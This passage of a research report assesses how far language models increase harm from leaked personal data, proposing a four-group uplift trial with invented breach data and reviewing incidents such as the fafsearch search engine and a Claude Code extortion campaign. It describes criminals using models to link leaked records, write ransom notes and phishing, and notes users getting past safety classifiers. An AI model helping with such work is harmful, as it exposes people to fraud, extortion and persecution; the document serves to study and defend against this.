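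GAO's interviews also give some support to the idea that the labour needed to misuse stolen data protected people. Secret Service officials said that using stolen card numbers was much easier and took less labour than using personal details to open new accounts. GAO reasoned that a very large breach might pose less risk to each person because identity theft takes resources. Language models could weaken this protection if those resources were mainly the time to read and assemble records, but would weaken it much less if they were mainly mules and forged documents.

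Researchers can look for changes in the total number of victims instead of tracing individual cases. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) combines a national survey of identity theft victims with a record of breaches from 2008 to 2021. It groups breaches of at least 10 million records into 19 events and compares the six months before each event with the six months after. When the analysis allowed one or two months for victims to discover the theft, there were about 175,000 to 190,000 more victims per month after these events than before them. There was no significant rise around months without a very large breach.

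If cash-out limited fraud to a fixed amount, new breaches would bring no extra victims. The rise suggests that fresh data did matter, perhaps because criminals could use new card numbers before banks cancelled them. Some of the rise may instead come from people who checked their statements after hearing about a breach and found older fraud. A language model cannot make a cancelled card work again, so the rise is not evidence that a model would make old card data usable.

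But Alkarmi and colleagues also found that the number of victims did not grow nearly as fast as the number of leaked records. They counted each record as 20% less useful every month after it leaked, and divided the number of identity theft victims by the resulting total. Their fitted rate fell from 75,205 victims a month per 100,000 records in January 2009 to 1,001 in September 2017. This supports the objection that data was plentiful, although better fraud detection may explain part of the fall.

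The rate includes victims whose data came from somewhere else, so it can't be read as the chance that a leaked record leads to fraud. When the researchers used it to project the effects of the 2009 breach at Heartland, a payment processor, they got 171.8 million victims from about 130 million records. They also had to estimate the number of victims in months the survey did not cover. The study is most useful as a baseline, since its data end before chatbots were widely used.

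Some harm never appears as a reported fraud. *Breached and Denied* (Pang and Vance, 2025) studied the 2012 theft of South Carolina's tax records by comparing applications for refinancing and home-improvement loans in the state's border counties with those in neighbouring counties of Georgia and North Carolina. Over the next five years, the value of denied applications in the South Carolina counties rose by $179 per person per year, or 22.1%, relative to the other counties. Black and Hispanic applicants were affected more. The comparison cannot identify which applicants had been victims of fraud, and an earlier study of the same breach found no significant change in how residents used credit.

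The stolen files also covered 1.9 million dependents, many of them presumably children. A child who was three in 2012 turns 18 in 2027, ten years after Pang and Vance's data end. An evaluator who studied only the first few years would miss any synthetic identity built on that child's number.

### Whether AI also eases the later stages

The cash-out objection depends on AI speeding up only the analysis, but AI might also help fraudsters pass identity checks, which would affect the supply of mules. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley thought thieves would struggle to open their own accounts under false names because US banks required customers to appear at a branch with identification. Many banks now open accounts online. Timoney says fraudsters increasingly use synthetic identities to open their own accounts, which saves them from recruiting and paying mules.

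*What Is Real?*, an article from the Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement programme, says that AI-generated documents, selfies and videos can now satisfy banks' identity checks, including liveness checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera. The article does not report how often the fakes succeed. It repeats an outside estimate that synthetic identity fraud grew eight-fold worldwide in 2025. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the fall in US lenders' exposure.

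Not all of the change is due to AI. FedPayments Improvement notes that bots and scripts had already let criminals open accounts quickly and in large numbers. An evaluator should include bots, scripts and online account opening in the baseline.

AI could also take over conversations with victims. FedPayments Improvement's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* says that automation increases the scale of scams because the fraudster no longer has to reply manually. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a chatbot with more than 10,000 monthly users that was marketed to romance scammers, which shows there is demand for such help.

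Conversation matters for cash-out because a persuaded victim sends the money themselves. Florêncio and Herley's argument depends on banks being able to reverse transfers that the customer never authorised. The mule in their example loses that protection by authorising the wire, and a scam victim may lose it in the same way. The scammer still needs somewhere to receive the money, but has much less reason to fear that the bank will reverse the transfer.

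Two recent reports show increases in some measures of fraud, but neither separates AI from other causes. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026) surveyed more than 400 risk professionals at financial institutions in late 2025. They reported more fraud attempts and losses and growing use of impersonation and stolen credentials. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) reports that account takeovers increased 37% in 2025, to 3.14% of suspected digital fraud, while the overall rate of suspected fraud declined. Timoney expects AI to increase fraud in general but is "not overly concerned" that synthetic identity fraud will grow out of control.

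### Extortion

A blackmailer has to find a damaging secret, contact the person and collect a payment. The victim makes the payment, and if it is in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse it. Cash-out is therefore less likely to be the bottleneck in blackmail than in account takeover.

Suppose a leak contains 10,000 people's mailboxes, and one in 200 holds a secret that its owner would pay $5,000 to hide. If reading a mailbox takes five hours, a blackmailer needs 1,000 hours on average to find each victim and earns $5 an hour, so few people would bother. If a model reads each mailbox for $2, finding a victim costs $400, and the blackmailer is limited instead by how many victims they can contact and how many of them pay.

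The harm also depends on how victims respond. Many may refuse to pay, or doubt that the blackmailer will delete anything. Anthropic describes an extortionist whose AI-written plans included threatening individuals named in stolen files, which shows that criminals consider such threats but not how well they work. To estimate losses, an evaluator needs to know the share of victims who pay as well as how many secrets a model finds. The distress of receiving a credible threat is a harm even when nobody pays.

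### Harms with no cash-out step

Florêncio and Herley suggest that the public may be fortunate that hackers want money. Banks have centuries of experience with fraud, and getting money out is much harder than causing damage. Someone who wants to frighten or punish a person doesn't need a money mule, and the bank's defences don't protect the victim. Finding and understanding the information may then be the main obstacle, so a model's uplift could be larger than it is for fraud.

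Publishing someone's home address is the simplest case, because the harm begins as soon as the address is online. The attacker needs to find the right person and confirm that the address is current. Data brokers already sell many addresses, so the uplift should be greatest against people who have made themselves hard to find, such as someone who moved to escape a violent partner and whose new address appears only in a company's leaked files.

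Stalking adds the stage of approaching the victim, which AI does not make much easier. A stalker has only one target and may search for weeks, so saving labour matters less than it does to a fraudster with thousands of targets. The model matters more if it finds someone the stalker would not have found without it. An evaluator should therefore measure how many hard-to-find people an unskilled user can locate with and without the model, and put less weight on the labour saved per person.

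State persecution can involve far more people. Suppose a government obtains leaked messages from 2 million people and has 40 analysts who can each assess 50 people a day. Checking everyone would take 1,000 working days, so the analysts would probably concentrate on known activists. A model could make it practical to check everyone. Police and prison capacity might still limit how many people the government could arrest, but it could dismiss thousands from public jobs or refuse them passports with little more than a list of names.

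A fraudster who matches the wrong records usually wastes money, which discourages careless matching. But a government may lose very little by punishing the wrong person, so it might use a system with 50% precision that a fraudster would reject. If it punished 10,000 people on that basis, 5,000 of them would be misidentified, and a measure that counted only correct matches would miss the harm to them.

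There is much less evidence for these harms than for fraud. Anthropic's tests of locating people show that models can do part of the analysis, but they don't show how often anyone would act on the results. A government may also already have enough analysts, or prefer to use informants. The main reason to expect larger uplift is therefore that there is no later obstacle to these harms.

| Harm | Main stages after obtaining the data | Likely limiting stage | Evidence about the limit |
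|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account takeover | Log in, transfer money, withdraw it | Moving money beyond the bank's reach | Moderate for US consumers, but mostly from 2011 |
| Synthetic identity fraud | Invent a person, pass checks, build credit, borrow, disappear | Passing checks and maintaining a credit history | Limited; official descriptions agree, but loss figures conflict |
| Scams in which the victim sends the money | Choose a victim, persuade them, receive the money | Conversation, then access to receiving accounts | Weak; little measurement of AI's contribution |
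| Extortion of individuals | Find a secret, make contact, collect payment | Finding secrets, then victims' willingness to pay | Weak; cases without payment rates |
| Publishing an address | Identify the person, confirm the address, post it | Finding a current address | Weak; tests of capability only |
| Stalking | Find the person, confirm the address, approach them | Finding the person, if they are hidden | Very weak; mostly reasoning |
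| State persecution | Identify people, select targets, punish them | Analysis for cheap punishments, police capacity for arrests | Very weak; mostly reasoning |

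## Designing an experiment that separates the model from the data

A criminal who uses a language model on leaked data has two advantages, and the result does not show how much each contributed. An experiment can separate their effects by giving some people the model, some the data, some both and some neither.

The trial proposed here assigns participants at random to those four groups. The data is an invented breach corpus, a set of fake leaks about people who do not exist. Everyone has the same conventional tools, including a search engine, a database and ordinary record-linkage software. The task is to build as many correct profiles as possible in a day, each with a person's name, current address, birth date and employer. Suppose the groups average these numbers of correct profiles:

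| | No breach corpus | Breach corpus |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 2 | 6 |
| Language model | 5 | 40 |

The model adds 3 profiles a day for people without the corpus and 34 for people with it. The difference between those gains, 31, is called the interaction. It is the extra output that appears only when someone has both the model and the data:

interaction = 40 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 31

The formula adds the 2 back because subtracting both 5 and 6 removes it twice.

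Testing the model and the data separately would show gains of 3 profiles for the model and 4 for the data, but a person with both can produce 38 extra profiles. For a fraudster who already holds the data, the model's uplift is 34 profiles, so an evaluator should report that figure too.

### Adding or multiplying

In ratio terms, the model multiplies output by 2.5 without the corpus (5/2) and by about 6.7 with it (40/6). Both scales show here that the model helps more when the data is available, but they can disagree in other cases.

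The group with both the model and the corpus would produce 9 profiles if the two gains added and 15 if they multiplied. Any result between 9 and 15 gives a positive interaction on the additive scale and a negative one on the ratio scale. At 12 profiles, for example, the additive interaction is 3, but the model multiplies output by 2 with the corpus and by 2.5 without it.

The additive scale is better for estimating harm because it counts profiles, and each profile describes a person someone could target. Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is small. If the group with neither the model nor the corpus had averaged 1 profile instead of 2, the additive interaction would barely change, from 31 to 30. But the ratio for the model's effect without the corpus would double from 2.5 to 5, close to the ratio of 6.7 with the corpus. The evaluator should choose the main scale before seeing any results.

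### Two phishing experiments

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI tool that profiled people from web searches and wrote them phishing emails. They randomly assigned 101 people to four groups. Of those who received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails the tool wrote by itself, and 56% when a human could correct the tool's work. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per person, though the researchers timed this on only four people.

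The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person, so the experiment changed both the writer and the amount of personal detail. Participants had also stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the tool find the right person. With about 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

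A later study came much closer to a two-by-two design. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They reported these click rates:

| Writer | Generic email | Personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 3.7% | 10.0% |

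The interaction is negative, at about −14 percentage points, because personal information helped the human writer much more than the model. But the human, a senior researcher, spent seven minutes on each personalised email, while the model took about 45 seconds. At those speeds, the researcher would get roughly 2 clicks per hour and the model, running on one graphics card, would get 8. An evaluator who scored only email quality would conclude that the model was worse than a person and miss the uplift from writing emails faster.

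Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation by the model almost triples the click rate, but the groups they compare differ because employees with no public information online received only generic emails. Among employees who did have public information, generic emails got click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, so the true effect of personalisation was probably smaller. An experiment that randomly assigns both the data and the model avoids this problem.

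### Inventing the people and their records

In experiments on real accounts, the known answers had to come from people who had linked their own profiles or from splitting one account in two. An evaluator who uses invented people knows the correct answer for every record and exposes no victims.

The trial team could invent a population of, say, 50,000 people with families, jobs, house moves and changes of surname. It would then generate each fake leak from the population as it stood on a particular date, so older leaks contain older addresses. Next it would add errors such as misspelt names, false birth dates, relatives who share an email address, and test customers like those Hunt found in the Carhartt files. Many people should appear in only one leak, because precision looks too high when everyone has a match.

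The error rates should resemble those in real leaks, but the team does not need to hold stolen data to match them. A breached company or a notification service could report how often fields are blank or contradict each other in records it already holds lawfully.

The corpus also needs emails, CVs and customer-service messages, because models should help most with free text. A language model can write these cheaply, but its text may be unusually easy for the same model to interpret. Using several models and some human writers would reduce this problem, and the team could check whether each model scores better on text it wrote.

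Some of the invented people should be impossible to identify. Anthropic designed its account-linking test so that a perfect score was very unlikely, and compared each model's score with the theoretical maximum. Without that maximum, readers can't tell whether a model that found 40 people found most of those it could have or only a tenth of them.

Finally, the invented people need a public presence. Nobody could find them on the real internet, so both groups without the corpus would score zero. The interaction would then be 40 − 0 − 6 + 0 = 34, the same as the model's uplift for someone with the data, and the two extra groups would be a waste of money. All four groups should therefore search a closed, invented version of the web, with its own directories, social media and data-broker listings.

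### Recruiting novices and experts

Human uplift studies are trials that compare people with and without AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. The interviewees explained that researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers.

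For leaked data, the novices could be people who can use a spreadsheet but cannot program. The experts could be fraud investigators and data engineers who have linked records before. A model may let novices do something they could not do at all without it, while mostly saving experts time. Suppose experts with the corpus produce 30 profiles a day without a model and 60 with one. Their output only doubles, but they gain 30 profiles, almost as many as the novices' 34.

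The team should randomise novices and experts separately and balance the groups by experience with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Paying for each correct profile and deducting money for each wrong one would be closer to a fraudster's incentives than an hourly wage.

### Scoring accuracy, time and cost

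A count of correct profiles leaves out the wrong ones, so the evaluator should also report precision and recall for each group, along with working time and cost. At a wage of $120 a day, a participant who produces 6 correct profiles in a day costs $20 per correct profile, while one who produces 40 with $40 of model fees costs $4 per correct profile.

Researchers should measure time with computer logs, because people judge their own speed badly. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 of their own tasks. It decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

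In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of 9%. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Bowley reports that developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which the comparison required. Even in the original trial, one participant held back important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

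In a trial with a breach corpus, the evaluator can avoid the second problem by giving participants a fixed list of invented people. Participants can still drop out, so the evaluator should report how many leave each group and keep those who left in the analysis.

Self-reports are still common. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gave reasons to doubt that such gains are as large as reported, including that its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. An evaluator can ask participants how much the model helped, but should never use their answers as the measure of uplift.

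### Choosing the sample size

The largest trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows what can go wrong. Its 153 participants spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and about half also had language models. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

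The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but so few participants succeeded that they calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also recorded smaller steps, and the group with models did better on 21 of 22. In a trial with leaked data, those steps could be finding a person's records, linking them and choosing the current address. Before fixing the sample size, the team should also run a pilot to see how many profiles people produce without a model.

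Estimating the interaction as precisely as a difference between two groups takes four times as many participants, if scores vary equally in all four groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning the sample size specifically for interactions and requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects.

Suppose scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 profiles a day. At that p-value, fewer than ten people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting an interaction of 31. Detecting an interaction of 5 would take about 270 people per group, or nearly 1,100 in total, whereas the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. Having each participant build more profiles only partly makes up for a small sample, because one person's profiles all depend on that person's skill. The team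 should also use several corpora, in case one happens to suit the model.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift trials should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, without formal hypothesis tests, rather than aim for statistical power. That is good advice for a pilot, where the team needs to see how people approach the task. But threat modelling requires a number, so an estimate with a range that reflects its uncertainty is more useful there than a description or a statement that the result is significant.

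### Helping participants use the model well

A trial measures what people manage to do with a model, which may be much less than the model can do. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the participants given a model never uploaded an image to it, and heavier users did no better at growing cells.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger uplift on biology tasks done at a computer. Its 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Exploiting leaked data is also computer work, so this result may be a better guide than the laboratory trial. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so even this trial probably understated what the models could contribute.

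Participants in the breach trial should have several days to practice on a separate corpus. They should also be able to run the model over whole files, since someone who has to paste records into a chat window one at a time gets little benefit from the model's ability to read large amounts of text quickly. If scores are still rising on the last day, the trial was too short.

The team could also have a specialist set up the model to work through the corpus on its own. The results would suggest what a novice could achieve with a ready-made tool bought from someone more skilled.

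### Testing with safeguards on and off

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. This is the right choice for estimating what a model can do, but customers normally get the version with safeguards. A trial can include both versions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a three-group Anthropic trial from 2024 with 30 experts. The trial used the ordinary Claude 3 and a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and found no significant uplift.

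The evaluator should measure the effect of safeguards rather than assume it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Safeguards may be even less effective for leaked data, where many requests look harmless.

The experiment should also test an open model. Suppose participants with the corpus produce 40 profiles with safeguards off, 25 with them on, and 35 with an open model. The safeguards appear to cut the uplift from 34 to 19, but a fraudster hindered by them can switch to the open model and still get an uplift of 29.

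### Repeating the trial as models improve

Any result will soon be out of date. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and that companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. The post proposes in-depth trials about every six months, with cheaper automated tests in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there.

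Models can also change during a trial. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model began refusing many more requests after an update. The team should use a fixed version and record that version and its settings.

Users may also become more skilled between trials. Including the same downloaded open model in every trial is a good way to separate their improvement from the models' improvement. Suppose people using that model produce 40 profiles a day in the first trial and 50 a year later, when people using a new model produce 70. Of the new model's 30 extra profiles over the first trial, about 10 come from more skilled users and 20 from the better model. Each trial should also have new groups without a model, because people who always work with AI may become worse at working without it.

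### Ethics review and security

Phishing experiments involve difficult ethical choices because they target real people. Heiding and colleagues, with approval from a university review board, told participants that they would receive targeted marketing emails and explained the deception afterwards. Czybik and colleagues had no such board, so they worked with data protection officers and an elected staff council. Employees could not opt out, but the researchers checked every email by hand, removed four, and did not link clicks to individuals.

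The proposed trial needs no deception, since the participants know what they are doing and their targets are invented. The main danger is that it trains people to exploit leaks and produces a tested method. An ethics board should review the training material as well as the consent forms. Participants should work on closed machines and take no materials home, which also makes it harder for them to use AI secretly. Before publishing, the team should remove anything that would work as instructions. Lermen and colleagues, for example, withheld their agent, exact prompts and tool configurations.

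Too much secrecy makes a result impossible to judge, though. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that companies often do not report whether participants had a day or a week. The team can safely publish the time allowed, the tools, the group sizes and the error rates, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

### Signs that the result is misleading

A weak baseline is the easiest way to exaggerate uplift. The clearest sign of one is that a standard linkage program, run by the trial team with ordinary settings, outperforms the participants who have the corpus but no model. Some of the apparent uplift then comes from those participants not knowing how to use the program. Giving every participant a ready-to-run version would fix this.

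Participants who are supposed to work without AI can still get help from it, which makes uplift look too small. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted occasional use. Search engines with built-in AI summaries can cause the same problem. Letting participants admit to cheating at the end of the trial without losing pay helps the team find out how common it was.

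Invented data that is too clean can bias the result in either direction. Tidy tables help conventional software, which hides some of the model's uplift, while neatly written messages full of personal details make the model look better than it would on a real leak. Two signs of overly clean data are that ordinary software links a far larger share of the invented records than a company can link in its own files, and that participants rarely come across two people they could plausibly confuse.

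If the trial used real people, the model's training data might include information about them. Invented people mostly solve this problem, but later models may train on the trial's corpus if it leaks or the team publishes it. The team can test for this by giving the model only the invented names and asking for the other details. If the model does better than guessing, its training data may have included the answers, or the population may be too predictable. Either way, the team should create new people for every trial.

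The easiest mistake is to count a correct profile as a harm. In the phishing study by Czybik and colleagues, the people with the most public information were the least likely to click on personalised emails. This may be because the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose specific details, although well-documented people may also be more careful. A click also doesn't mean that someone lost money, and the difficulty of cashing out may still limit how many people a fraudster can harm.

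## Checking the estimate against real incidents

An experiment with invented leaks shows what people can do with a language model, but not how often criminals do it. The main check on how often they do it is reports of real incidents. The evaluator searches these reports for the stockpile effect, the extra harm that occurs because AI makes already-leaked data usable. The reports are easy to misread because many cases that involve both AI and stolen data have nothing to do with old leaks.

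### Questions to ask about an incident

An evaluator can ask the same five questions about every report:

1. Had the data already leaked? It belongs to the latent stockpile only if other people could already get it when the operation began.
2. What did the model do? It may have helped someone break in, write software, read files or compose threats. Only help with exploiting the old data counts towards the stockpile effect.
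3. What would have happened without the model? The best clue is a similar operation that did not use one.
4. Who was harmed? Most people in a database may never suffer anything, so the number of records is a poor guide to the number of victims.
5. Who is making the claim? Criminals, victims, AI companies and security firms see different parts of an incident, and each may gain from telling it a certain way.

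Few reports contain answers to all five questions. If a case clearly involves old data and a model but nobody counted the victims, it shows that this kind of misuse happens, but not how much harm it does.

### The fafsearch search engine

The best-documented case of AI-assisted misuse of old leaks is fafsearch. Anthropic attributes it to one French-speaking hacktivist, who used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen AI keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identifies the victims as French far-right organisations.

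The hacktivist loaded fafsearch with tens of millions of rows of leaked data, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of the justice system, and combined them with material from their own break-ins, including records of party members and donors. One break-in produced about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The new thefts showed who supported the movement, and the older leaks could add other details about the same people. Only the harm from those added details counts toward the stockpile effect, because the new thefts would have exposed the supporters anyway.

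Claude's main contribution to fafsearch was software that loaded breach files, put identity and telephone numbers into a standard format, compared the old leaks with the newly stolen data and ranked the results. Once built, such a program can search millions more rows without a language model. An evaluation that tested only how well a model reads records would miss this kind of uplift, and banning the account would not shut down the finished search engine.

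It is harder to say what would have happened without Claude, because people had already merged French leaks. *French Citizens Data Breach* (Have I Been Pwned, 2024) describes a database of more than 90 million rows, compiled from several breaches, that someone had left open to the public by September 2024. It contained 28 million different email addresses. *Vos données personnelles accessibles en deux clics* (Hue, 2026) reports that search engines for leaked data, which the French press calls "lookups", were long confined to the dark web and specialised apps but are increasingly available on the ordinary web. *Un moteur de recherche pirate permet de retrouver les données volées* (Loupia, 2026) reports that anyone could type the name of the politician Marine Le Pen into one of them and get her telephone number within seconds.

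Claude probably let one person build fafsearch while also breaking into organisations, but it did not make a new kind of search engine possible, since an ordinary database can run a service like that. Suppose the hacktivist could have written fafsearch in six weeks without AI and needed one week with it. The uplift would be five weeks of labour, and much the same harm might have followed a little later without AI. If the hacktivist could not have written fafsearch without AI, nearly all the harm from it would count as uplift. An evaluator who can't tell which is true should report both as the ends of a range.

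The estimate also depends on how many people were behind the operation. Anthropic stresses that a single person created the platform. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) describes what appears to be the same operation but leaves open whether one hacker or a team was behind it. If it was a team, AI may have replaced less labour than Anthropic believes.

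The harm is real, but nobody has measured it. The hacktivist published the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the movement. For someone whose political views were private, that exposure is harmful even if nothing else happens. Paquette mentions thousands of people linked to a party or to the magazine *Frontières*, which is a better starting point for counting victims than tens of millions of rows. Measuring the harm properly would also require counting the searches and the people who were later threatened, dismissed or attacked.

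### Soraki and the stealer-log profiles

Anthropic's second French case involves a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. This person ran a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's platform, Soraki, also combined several French breach datasets into a searchable service. One dataset held the records of about 400,000 telecoms customers, including bank account numbers.

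Soraki is weaker evidence than fafsearch. Its operator was also stealing new data, so an evaluator would need to know when each dataset leaked and who took it. Anthropic reports that the operator used a stolen AI key to keep developing the card shop, but that doesn't show how much AI helped merge the leaks. The harm is also unknown without figures for sales or losses.

French lookups can hurt people even if AI had no part in building them. *« Ne payez jamais »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that one widely shared lookup now offers to delete people's records for a fee. The deletion is worthless, and European law already entitles people to have their data erased for free. This is a rare case where victims can see old data being used against them. The operator also avoids the usual cash-out problem because victims pay them directly.

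More leaks could explain the growth of these services just as well as AI could. The security company CloudSEK tracks stolen data, hacktivist claims and other France-related items on criminal forums and channels, and its count rose from fewer than 300 a month in mid-2024 to more than 1,400 in January 2026 (International Security Journal, *CloudSEK reports on latest dark web activity targeting France*). An evaluator who attributed every new lookup to AI would ignore this much larger supply of material.

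The third case comes from Anthropic's August 2025 report, which describes someone who connected Claude to a set of stealer logs and demonstrated the results on a Russian-speaking criminal forum. The system sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories such as social media and games, ranked them by visit frequency, and profiled the victim's behaviour.

The case is relevant to the stockpile effect because the model worked directly on logs that were already stolen. But part of the work needed no language model. A short program can count visits and look up websites in a list of categories, and a person can infer a lot from the website names, as Hunt did. The model's advantage would be making such judgements for thousands of people at once. Anthropic says the method allowed analysis at scale, but doesn't give the number of profiles or an example of one that led to a crime. The examples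 may also have been unusually good, because a forum demonstration is a kind of advertisement.

In the same report, the tactics listed for a service that creates synthetic identities are copied word for word from the case about a card shop. The evaluator should leave out the synthetic identity case until Anthropic corrects it, even though it sounds relevant to leaked data.

### Cases that begin with a new theft

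In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped the criminal break in, copy files, analyse the victims' finances and write ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. This case does not measure the stockpile effect, because the criminal stole new files rather than using data that had already leaked.

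The same person stole the data and used it straight away, so it had never been part of the stockpile of leaked data. This crime would not have happened if the model had only been able to read old leaks. The same is true of a case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which a Russian-speaking criminal took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale.

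An evaluator can still learn something from these cases about what models can do with loose files. The cases may also add to the stockpile later if the criminals publish the files. If a different criminal then uses a model to find blackmail material in them, that second crime is part of the stockpile effect.

The ransomware group TITAN says its AI system sorts stolen documents by sensitivity, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom a company could pay. It says the system handles up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. *ИИ-вымогатели* (Самусенко, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports these claims. The newspaper got them from Positive Technologies, a security company that recommends two of its own products in the article.

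Models read text in tokens of roughly four characters, so processing 700 gigabytes of plain text in an hour would mean reading about 175 billion tokens, or nearly 49 million a second. If one graphics card could read 20,000 tokens a second, TITAN would need more than 2,400 cards, or about 24 if only 1% of the material were text worth reading. The claim could therefore be true if the system skips most of what it receives, but the 700 gigabytes would then be a poor measure of how much a model read.

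Irina Mezheneva, an analyst at another security company, tells the newspaper that AI has made it easier to sort stolen material, write phishing emails and write code, but has not radically simplified breaking into a network and staying there. If she is right, AI should affect old leaks at least as much as new thefts, because someone who uses old leaks can skip the break-in, which is still difficult. This is one expert's opinion, though, and TITAN's victims are companies it has just robbed.

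Criminals can also pretend to have analysed data. For *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, Snape (2026) interviewed lawyers at the firm Kennedys, who have seen ransomware groups send victims AI-generated assessments of their legal risks. One assessment cited the maximum penalties without considering what type of data was involved. The lawyers do not know whether the groups always have the files they describe, and some assessments may rest on guesses about what data such a company would normally hold. AI may help frighten victims into paying, which is a harm, but a threat based on guesses needs no leaked data.

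### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
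|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Hiding malicious code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from compromised computers | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

More than half of the accounts used AI to help collect data, but collection happens during a theft. Exfiltration (copying data out of the victim's network) and impact (the stage at which attackers do damage) each made up only 2.8% of all observed actions. The use of AI for automated exfiltration rose by 6.2% between the first and second halves of the year, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets such changes as a shift towards what attackers do once inside a network.

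That is easy to confuse with work on data after it has left the network. We can learn very little about such work from the study, because Guru and colleagues describe no category for searching old leaks, joining records or choosing people to defraud. All their observations fitted somewhere in the catalogue, so any such work was either absent from the observations or classified under another category. They propose new categories for AI agents that run attacks autonomously, but these would not cover work on leaked data either.

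The researchers' choice of accounts widens the gap. Anthropic had banned all of the accounts under its cyber rules, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify. A fraudster who asked Claude to match two customer tables might have broken a different rule or gone unnoticed, so the absence of such people from the study is not evidence that they are rare.

The study's most alarming result is also weak evidence of harm. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The rating adds scores for the attacker, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly without a known victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

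Anthropic could make a future version much more useful for this purpose by adding a category for work on stolen data and recording the data's age. Even three rough age groups (under a month, one month to two years, and over two years) would separate most extortion from most use of the stockpile.

### Evidence from other companies, police and criminals

OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of misuse on their services. By asking the same questions about those cases, the evaluator could find out whether Anthropic's pattern is peculiar to Claude. The evaluator should also check that two reports don't describe the same evidence. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, for example, includes results from 11 of the 12 months in Anthropic's study. Euronews bases its account of the French hacktivist on Anthropic's report, so that account isn't independent confirmation.

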